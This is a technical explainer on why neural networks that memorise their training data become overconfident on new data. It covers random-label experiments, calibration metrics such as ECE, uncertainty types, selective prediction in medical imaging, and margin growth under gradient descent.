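# Why neural networks that memorise their training data are overconfident on new data, and what corrects it

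## Memorised training sets, confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a small photograph, and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as 97% for cat and 2% for dog. Engineers tune the network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, on examples already labelled with a class. Modern networks have so many weights that they can fit every one of these examples, including any with the wrong label. Researchers call this memorisation, or interpolation.

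The same network makes mistakes on new photographs, but its probabilities often don't fall to match its lower accuracy. It may assign 99% probability to its answers and get one in ten of them wrong. Researchers disagree about the cause of this overconfidence. Some blame memorisation itself, some limited data, and some the network's design and earlier training. Others blame relying on one setting of the weights when many would fit the examples equally well. Proposed remedies range from rescaling a finished network's outputs to averaging the outputs of several networks.

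### Held-out data, logits and confidence

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Researchers normally train a network on 50,000 of them and keep 10,000 aside. The training error is the share of the 50,000 that the trained network gets wrong. Researchers want to know the probability that the network will misclassify a new image from the same source, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the true risk in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They can't compute it because they have only a sample from that source, so they estimate it with the test error, the share of the 10,000 images kept aside that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

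Held-out data consists of examples kept out of training, either to test a finished model or to adjust one of its settings. Careful researchers use separate held-out sets for testing and adjustment, because a setting chosen for its results on certain images will look slightly better on those images than on new ones.

For each input, the last layer of the network puts out one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

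$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its confidence.

A network choosing among three classes might output logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network predicts cat with confidence 0.867. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. It is 0.14 if the label is cat and 2.14 if it is dog. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.982. The loss falls to 0.02 if the label is cat and rises to 4.02 if it is dog. Confidence can change without affecting accuracy because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while confidence also depends on how far that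 logit is above the others.

Cross-entropy, averaged over unlimited fresh data, reaches its minimum exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Minimising it on a finite training set does not guarantee that they will match.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a network can memorise. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one picked at random from the ten classes, then trained ordinary networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. Nothing in a picture helps to predict a random label, so a network can only get the training set right by memorising it.

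Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, well-known convolutional designs that slide small filters across an image. A third was the same Inception network without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent, with all explicit regularisation (discussed below) switched off. All five reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

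| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
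| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Blind guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. The same Inception network, trained in the same way, therefore has a generalisation gap of about 14 points with true labels and about 90 points with random ones, although its training accuracy is 100% in both cases. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, by learning the remaining signal and memorising the rest, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

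They also shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order and, in another version, replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Training error still went to zero. It started to fall sooner than with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same category and so are easier to tell apart. They reported no test accuracy for these runs, though with pure noise it could only be at chance level.

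The classical remedy for memorisation is regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues tried weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies). On true labels these helped a little, raising the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% with neither weight decay nor random cropping to 89.05% with both. On random labels they mostly failed to prevent memorisation. With weight decay at its usual strength, Inception and the larger perceptron still reached 100% training accuracy and the smaller perceptron reached 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. With random cropping, Inception reached 99.93%, though only after longer training and a slower decay of the learning rate.

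The results on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, were similar but less clear-cut. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without regularisation, and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Regularisation mattered more for real learning on ImageNet. Without any, test accuracy on the true labels fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

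A theorem in the same paper makes the networks' capacity less mysterious. For any $n$ distinct inputs, each consisting of $d$ numbers, there is a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights that reproduces any values one cares to assign to them. The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\ 0\}$$

and the proof is short. Pick a direction $a$ along which no two of the inputs land on the same spot, and number the inputs by their position on that line, $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$. Place the thresholds in between, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2$ and so on. The input at $x_1$ then activates only the first unit, so its target value settles $w_1$. The input at $x_2$ activates the first two units, and with $w_1$ already known its target settles $w_2$. Carry on to $w_n$ and every target is met. The direction costs $d$ weights, the thresholds $n$ and the multipliers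 another $n$.

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, and the smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many. Networks with enough weights to fit any labelling of their training set are called overparametrised. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It does not show that ordinary training would find them, though the experiments do, and it does not cover the network's output on inputs outside the training set.

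It is still an open question why the networks do so well on true labels when they could have memorised anything. The older theory bounds the generalisation gap by how many labellings a class of models can fit, so its bounds are uninformative for a class that fits all of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues review the newer proposals, most of which hold that training favours "simple" solutions among all those that fit, and find no theorem linking that kind of simplicity to good generalisation. The random-label test is now also used to measure memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extra output layer that learns random labels while the main network learns the real ones. Across networks of different widths, the accuracy of that layer correlates strongly with how well the whole network fits random labels when trained only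 on them.

These results concern accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues did not report how confident their networks were. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large networks of the time were overconfident. They suggested that such networks do overfit, and that the overfitting shows up "in probabilistic error rather than classification error". This was a conjecture about networks trained on true labels, and it needs separate evidence.

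Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 and recorded the full set of predicted probabilities after every pass through the data. On unseen images, the networks grew more confident as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The correct prediction for a new image in this task is 10% for each class, so the networks moved away from it as they became more confident. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights also gave increasingly different predictions for the same unseen image. These results show that memorising can produce confidence that has no basis. It is less clear whether memorising also explains the milder overconfidence of networks trained on good labels, because those networks learn real patterns as well. Attri and Guth leave open how far their findings extend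 to memorisation that was not deliberately induced.

### Measuring calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues write

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

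Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. A single prediction is either right (1) or wrong (0), so a confidence of 0.7 always differs from the outcome by 0.3 or 0.7.

Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points for a calibrated network lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap can be misleading if it comes from only a few images.

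The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number and does take the counts into account. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence.

Say a network makes 100 predictions. Eighty have a confidence of 0.99, and 72 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other twenty have a confidence of 0.70, and 12 are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.092. You can't tell from the ECE alone whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula takes absolute values. Here the average confidence is 0.932 and the overall accuracy is 0.84, so the network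 is overconfident.

ECE depends on which images are used to compute it. A network that has memorised its training set and assigns a probability of 0.999 to each image's training label has an ECE of 0.001 on those images. That is nearly perfect calibration, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the network is on new images, so overconfidence can only be detected with held-out data.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven defects of ECE. The most awkward is probably its dependence on the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If a network makes 50 predictions at 0.91 that are all right and 50 at 0.99 of which 45 are right, then with ten bins they all fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, and the ECE is zero. With twenty bins the two groups separate, and the ECE is 0.09.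 The standard version also looks only at the top class, so it would miss absurd probabilities for the second and third choices, which matters if, say, the second choice is a dangerous disease. A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. One that ignored the image and gave every CIFAR-10 class 10% would have an ECE of zero. An ECE therefore means little without the accuracy, and small differences in ECE between studies with different bins or different numbers of test images mean very little.

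### New inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

So far "new" has meant new images from the same source as the training images. Theorists and most benchmark studies use this setting, and Guo and colleagues assume it too, but the assumption often fails in practice. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) use the term distribution shift for a change in the world relative to the training set, and give the example of plants, which look very different after rain and after a drought. They treat separately inputs that do not belong to the task at all, such as a bird shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. Good calibration on held-out images from the original source is no evidence of good calibration in either situation. Distribution shift cannot explain overconfidence on same-source images, however, so the effect of memorisation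 is easier to isolate there.

A predicted probability can express two kinds of uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin and a word. Before a coin lands, nobody can do better than 50% for heads. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, is called aleatoric. Somebody who knows no Swahili may also give a 50% chance that "kichwa" means head rather than tail, but a dictionary would settle it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data should reduce it.

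A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels can be too coarse for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more photographs of the same size would not reduce it. A sharper camera would, so the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. If the picture is clear but shows a breed that is rare in the training set, the uncertainty is mostly epistemic. The uncertainty in the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 is aleatoric, like the coin's, because no number of extra examples would make the next label predictable.

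A single softmax output does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A network may give 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog because the picture is ambiguous or because the training set had too few like it. A network can be overconfident because it understates either kind. It understates the first when it memorises a label that could have gone either way, and the second when it uses only one set of weights although others that fit the training data equally well would give different predictions.

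The terms "aleatoric uncertainty" and "epistemic uncertainty" are used loosely. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) documents several different mathematical quantities that go by each name. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can stay at its maximum however much training data is added, if all of it comes from a region that carries no information about the case in question. A single observation from an informative region would remove that uncertainty. More data therefore helps only if it bears on the case in question.

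## What goes wrong when a network understates its uncertainty

How much harm overconfidence does depends on what people use the confidence for. In medical imaging, low-confidence predictions usually go to a physician for review. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) notes that a confident error can therefore skip this review, with potentially disastrous results.

### Deciding when to act alone

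Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 50 units, a physician's review costs 1, and the physician is always right. If the network is wrong with probability $q$, acting on its answer costs $50q$ on average. That is cheaper than a review only when $q$ is below 2%, so a hospital accepts answers with confidence above 98% and sends the rest to the physician.

If a network gives every image a confidence of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time, the hospital accepts every answer under this rule. It expects to pay 0.5 per image but pays 5 on average. If the network had the same accuracy but gave every image a confidence of 0.90, the rule would send every image to the physician, at a cost of 1 per image.

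Overconfidence does no harm here if the true and reported probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold. If an error cost only 5, accepting the network's answer would make sense whenever $q$ was below 20%. The hospital would then accept the answers whether it used the true or the reported probability, at an average cost of 0.5 per image.

Overconfidence also distorts the result when a physician combines the network's output with other evidence. Suppose the network gives a diagnosis a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, when the correct probability is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If an independent blood test favours the opposite diagnosis by a factor of 20, the network's odds drop to about 5 to 1, and its diagnosis still looks 83% likely. With the correct odds, the same test lowers the probability to 31%, and the physician should switch to the other diagnosis.

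### Scoring the probabilities

Cross-entropy punishes overconfidence more steeply. For a two-class network that is right with probability $a$ and always reports confidence $c$, the average cross-entropy is

$$-a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

which is smallest at $c = a$. The table gives its value for a network that is right 90% of the time, next to the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The last row is for a coin flip, which is right half the time.

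| Reported confidence | Accuracy | Mean cross-entropy | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.098 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.100 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 0.92 | 0.100 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.250 |

At a confidence of 0.9999, nearly all of the cross-entropy comes from the one prediction in ten that is wrong, which has a loss of 9.21. Each extra nine in the confidence adds about 0.23 to the average, without limit, so a network that is right nine times out of ten can have a worse cross-entropy than a coin flip. The squared difference hardly changes, because it cannot exceed 1 for a single prediction. In the hospital example, confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 lead to the same decisions and the same bill. A terrible cross-entropy therefore does not always mean terrible decisions, but it does mean that nobody should trust the probabilities as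 stated.

### Error bars from a fit that is too close

The same problem arises in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, and there the size of the error can be worked out exactly. Take a linear model with $p = 90$ adjustable weights and $n = 100$ training points, and let the noise in the data have variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares picks the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the training values. With 90 weights to play with, it fits much of the noise too. The average squared residual, the squared distance between a training value and its prediction, has an expected value of only

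$$\frac{n-p}{n}\,\sigma^2 = 0.1\,\sigma^2$$

Someone who judged the model by its training residuals would conclude that the noise variance is a tenth of what it really is.

The predictions for new points, meanwhile, are worse than the noise alone would make them, because the fitted noise has distorted the weights. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected squared error for independent Gaussian inputs, a result that for $p \le n$ goes back to Breiman and Freedman in 1983. If the model includes every input that matters, it is

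$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right) = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{90}{9}\right) = 11\,\sigma^2$$

The true variance of the errors is 110 times the variance estimated from the residuals, so the stated standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about ten times too small. An interval meant to contain 95% of new values would contain roughly 15%.

Statisticians usually divide the sum of squared residuals by $n - p$ instead of $n$, which gives the right noise variance on average. But the variance of the error on a new prediction is 11 times larger here. Noise (aleatoric uncertainty) accounts for one-eleventh of that variance. The rest comes from not knowing the weights (epistemic uncertainty), which no estimate of the noise includes. Linear regression has a standard formula for adding the epistemic part, but deep networks have no method as simple and exact.

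When a model has more weights than data points, its residuals are useless for estimating its error on new data. At $p = 200$ the model fits all 100 training values exactly, so the residuals are zero, as if its predictions were perfect. If it uses the smallest weights that achieve this fit, the formula of Belkin and colleagues gives an expected error of about $2\sigma^2$ plus half the squared length of the true weight vector. If that vector is short enough, the error is well below the $11\sigma^2$ at 90 weights, so memorising the training data need not ruin a model's predictions.

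### Networks that predict their own variance

A network can also be trained to output a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ along with its prediction $\mu(x)$, so that its error bars are wide for hard inputs and narrow for easy ones. The usual loss for a training point with value $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{\sigma^2(x)}\right]$$

The first term of the loss rewards a small variance, and the second penalises a variance that is small compared with the squared residual. For each training point, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared residual. If the network has memorised the point, the residual is close to zero, so the second term does little to stop the variance from shrinking. The slope of the loss with respect to the variance is then $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which grows as the variance shrinks. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Heteroskedastic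 Regression* that training therefore drives the variance towards zero at an accelerating rate. This loss has no lower limit, unlike cross-entropy, which stops at zero when confidence reaches 1.

A network that fits its training data exactly still makes errors on new points. If it predicts a standard deviation of 0.01 and misses by 1, the squared-error term of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood adds 5,000 to the loss. With a standard deviation of 1, it would add 0.5.

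Jordahn and colleagues trained such networks to predict people's ages from photographs and ten properties of small molecules. They then multiplied all the variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data. This reduced the test loss from 27.4 to 3.37 for ages, and from 281 to −1.94 for one of the molecular properties, an electron energy level. (The loss can be negative because it uses probability densities, which can exceed 1.) The losses before rescaling varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard error of 173 on the 281, but the loss clearly fell sharply for nine of the ten properties. It fell little on two tabular datasets, house prices and the release years of songs. Training stopped very early on those, and Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the networks had not yet fitted every training point.

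Regularising the network so that it can't fit every point is one remedy, but it is hard to get right. According to *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023), even a tiny amount of regularisation on the predicted values can cause the opposite failure, in which the model predicts the same value for every input and treats all the variation as noise. Jordahn and colleagues instead fitted the variance on held-out points, where the residuals reflect the network's errors on data it hasn't memorised. For one molecular property, 200 such points, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough to outperform the networks that had learned their variances during training.

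### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

Correcting the age predictor took only one constant, which suggests that its variances were in a sensible order but on the wrong scale. Jordahn and colleagues often found this, but on four of the molecular properties, the networks trained in the usual way gave nearly the same variance to every molecule, so the variances had no useful order to recover.

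A classifier can rank its predictions well while giving bad probabilities. Suppose training triples all the logits of a calibrated two-class network. This cubes the odds, so a confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.927 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.9986. Both are now far too high, but the second prediction is still more likely to be correct.

For some purposes, all that matters is how a network ranks examples by confidence. One is active learning, which Gawlikowski and colleagues list as a use of uncertainty estimates. Researchers ask for labels on the examples the model is least sure about, and they don't need to know how unsure it is. Another is selective prediction, in which a system answers only when a confidence score is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases.

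The hospital in the earlier example can reduce its costs even if the network's probabilities stay as wrong as before, by choosing its threshold from error counts on held-out images instead of trusting the reported confidence. Suppose the network gives 600 of 1,000 images a confidence of 0.9999 and is right on 594 of them. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 306, so overall accuracy is still 90%. With a threshold of 0.98, the hospital accepts every prediction, and the 100 errors cost 5,000. With a threshold of 0.995, it accepts only the 600 more confident predictions. Their six errors cost 300 and reviewing the other 400 images costs 400. The total of 700 is less than the 1,000 it would cost to review every image. Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, described later, use held-out data in a similar way to set their thresholds.

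*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the ideal system makes no errors until it accepts more than 90% of cases. Part of the gap between real and ideal comes from ranking cases in the wrong order. Rescaling the confidences with an increasing function can't change the order, so it barely narrows the gap, even when it greatly improves calibration. A perfectly calibrated network is also no help in choosing which images to review if it gives them all the same confidence.

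Ranking predictions by confidence can also fail for some groups while working on average. If a network is more overconfident about a rare disease than about common ones, its errors on the rare disease rank too high and are not sent for review. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions in this way, even when the overall calibration error looks small.

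### Selective reading of mammograms

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues tested selective prediction on breast cancer screening in the Netherlands, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the design. The researchers used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that surfaced between screenings. A network gave each examination a score for the probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, the examination went to two radiologists. Otherwise the network's score alone determined whether to recall the woman for further tests. The researchers set the thresholds for uncertainty and recall on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

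Of the eight measures of uncertainty tested, the best was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when that probability is 0.5 and falls towards zero as it nears 0 or 1. With only two possible outcomes, entropy ranks cases in the same order as confidence does. Verboom warned that the cancer score is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. Choosing the threshold based on results avoided this problem.

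| | Hybrid reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 61.9% | 100% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.7 | 23.9 |

The network was also more accurate on the examinations it was certain about. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scored a random examination with cancer above a random one without, was 0.96 on these and 0.87 on the rest. If it had not abstained when uncertain, it would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find a comparable number of cancers, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a summary of the study.

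These results are encouraging, but they come from one screening unit and one make of scanner. The reported rates also imply only about 77 cancers among the test examinations that the network decided alone, too few to rule out a modest loss. And because the study was retrospective, no radiologist worked under the new system. A later prospective study used a simpler rule, under which radiologists skipped the two-thirds of examinations that the AI rated low-risk (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much.

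A threshold chosen by its results on held-out cases is reliable only to the extent that new cases resemble them. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a similar system for deciding which thyroid nodules need a biopsy. On images from the original dataset, its ECE was 0.014 and it sent 31% of cases to a radiologist. They then applied it unchanged to 614 images from another dataset, which had a much smaller share of malignant nodules. The ECE rose to 0.190 and AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. The system sent 84% of these cases to the radiologist, which erred towards caution but saved little work.

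The hospital example also assumed that the physician is always right. In an experiment with simulated cases of acute respiratory failure, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding the AI's doubtful predictions made clinicians more likely to leave out treatments that patients needed. Undertreating this condition may do more harm than overtreating it.

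## The view that memorising the training set causes overconfidence

The most common explanation for overconfidence is that large networks memorise their training data. Lane calls it the usual explanation, and *h-calibration* (2025) cites thirteen works that suggest overfitting as a possible cause or report observing it alongside overconfidence. A network that gets every training label right can still lower its loss by becoming more certain of those labels. Because it makes no training errors, the extra certainty doesn't raise the loss on any training example. This certainty carries over to new images, including those the network gets wrong.

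### One label per image

If ten people labelled a blurry photograph, seven as a cat and three as a dog, the average cross-entropy would be lowest when the network gave cat a probability $p$ of 0.7. But a training set like CIFAR-10 has one label per photograph. If that label is cat, the loss is $-\ln p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. If it is dog, the loss is lowest at $p = 0$.

A network too small to memorise can still get this roughly right. If it can't distinguish between a hundred such photographs, it has to give them all about the same probability of being a cat, and if seventy are labelled cat, the best single value is 0.7. A network that can memorise can treat each photograph separately, pushing seventy of the probabilities towards 1 and thirty towards 0. This brings its average loss on them close to zero, while the small network's loss can't fall below 0.61.

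*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting the loss function for a known rate of label errors doesn't help when each example has only one label. Suppose random errors flip a fifth of the labels in a two-class problem, and the network gives a photograph probability $p$ of showing a cat. Engineers who know the error rate can score the network on the implied probability of the recorded label, which for a photograph labelled cat is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$. With many labels per photograph, this correction would recover the true probability of a cat. With only one, the implied probability is still highest at $p = 1$, so training still pushes the network towards certainty. Feng and colleagues trained networks with the exact error rates on mislabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Test accuracy peaked early,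 then fell to the level of networks trained without any correction. The corrected networks' accuracy improved steadily as the number of labels per image rose from one to ten.

Having one label per image explains overconfidence about ambiguous images. But many photographs are clear, and for those a probability close to 1 is about right. A network can also assign a 99% probability to "cat" when shown a clear photograph of an unusual dog. Explaining that error requires looking at how large the logits become.

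### Why larger logits keep paying off

The margin of an example is the logit of its correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. With two classes, a margin of $m$ gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The loss shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero.

A network that has memorised its training set has a positive margin on every training example. Multiplying the weights of its last layer by 3 triples all the logits and margins without changing the error rate. A training example's margin of 2 becomes 6, so the probability of its label rises from 0.88 to 0.998 and its loss falls from 0.127 to 0.0025. A misclassified held-out image's margin of −1 becomes −3, and its loss rises from 1.31 to 3.05 because the network now gives the wrong class a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.73.

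The next table extends the example. Every training margin starts at 2. On every held-out image, the larger logit starts 1 above the other, and 90% of the predictions are correct.

| Factor on the logits | Training loss | Held-out confidence | Held-out loss | Held-out ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.731 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.012 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.953 | 0.349 | 0.053 |
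| 6 | 0.000006 | 0.998 | 0.602 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The network starts out underconfident, and scaling up its logits improves its probabilities up to a factor of 2.2. Beyond that it becomes increasingly overconfident, while the training loss keeps falling. If the network made the same errors on 10% of its training images, its training loss would follow the held-out column, and scaling up the logits would stop reducing it at a factor of 2.2. Training errors therefore limit confidence, and memorisation removes that limit, which is probably the best argument for blaming memorisation.

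The first two rows of the table also show that growing margins sometimes improve calibration. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) likewise says that larger margins explain extreme confidence but do not by themselves imply poorer calibration. They increase the ECE when a group of predictions is already overconfident and its accuracy does not rise with its confidence.

### What gradient descent does with separable data

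Larger logits would lower the loss, but this does not prove that training will produce them. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that training does produce them for linear classifiers. Their classifier has a weight vector $w$ and predicts one of two classes from the sign of $w \cdot x$. The training data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector $w_*$ classifies every example correctly. The paper negates every input from the negative class so that the margin of example $n$ is simply $w \cdot x_n$.

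From any finite $w$, a small step in the direction of $w_*$ raises every margin and so lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite $w$, nor any other point where its slope is zero. But gradient descent with small enough steps always drives the slope towards zero, and here that can only happen if the weights grow without limit. The theorem describes how they do it. After $t$ steps,

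$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and in the worst case grows like $\log\log t$, so the first term eventually swamps it. The direction of the weights settles on that of $\hat{w}$, whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

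The margin grows logarithmically because of the shape of the loss. At a large margin $m$, the loss and the magnitude of its slope are both close to $e^{-m}$, so the margin grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$. The equation $dm/dt = e^{-m}$ has the solution $m = \ln t$, up to a constant. Going from a margin of 5 to 10 therefore takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did.

If $\hat{w}$ misclassifies a held-out example, that example's margin becomes more negative, also in proportion to $\log t$, and its loss grows at the same rate. One such example is enough to make the total held-out loss grow without limit. The error rate can keep falling meanwhile, because the direction of the weights is still improving.

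Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The second column gives the length of the last layer's weight vector.

| Passes through the data | Weight length | Training error | Training loss | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 10.4% | 0.55 |
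| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The weights grew roughly as the logarithm of the training time. The held-out loss more than doubled, while the error fell by over a quarter. If the misclassified images account for all of the final loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of two in a million for the right class. The same calculation after 50 passes gives an average loss of 4.2 and a probability of 1.5%.

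Soudry and colleagues write that the rising loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse", and they advise engineers to use the held-out error instead to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for anyone who needs only the predicted class, but not for a hospital that uses the probabilities to decide which images a physician should see.

The theorem covers a single layer of weights. Several years later, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended it to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$. Ordinary networks of rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs) have this property if they have no bias terms, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the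 length of the weight vector grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. The margins scale with the $L$-th power of that length, so they grow like $\log t$, as in the linear case.

Lyu and Li also sped the process up by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and after 9,000 passes the training loss was below $10^{-800}$. They recommended longer training because it made the networks more robust to small changes in the images, and they were not worried about calibration.

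Neither result covers the residual networks (ResNets) used in much of the calibration research, because these have shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers them for two-class problems. It shows that once the training loss is small enough, the weights grow without limit at the rate that Lyu and Li found, while their direction converges. This requires the shortcuts and other departures from the scaling rule to matter less and less as the weights grow.

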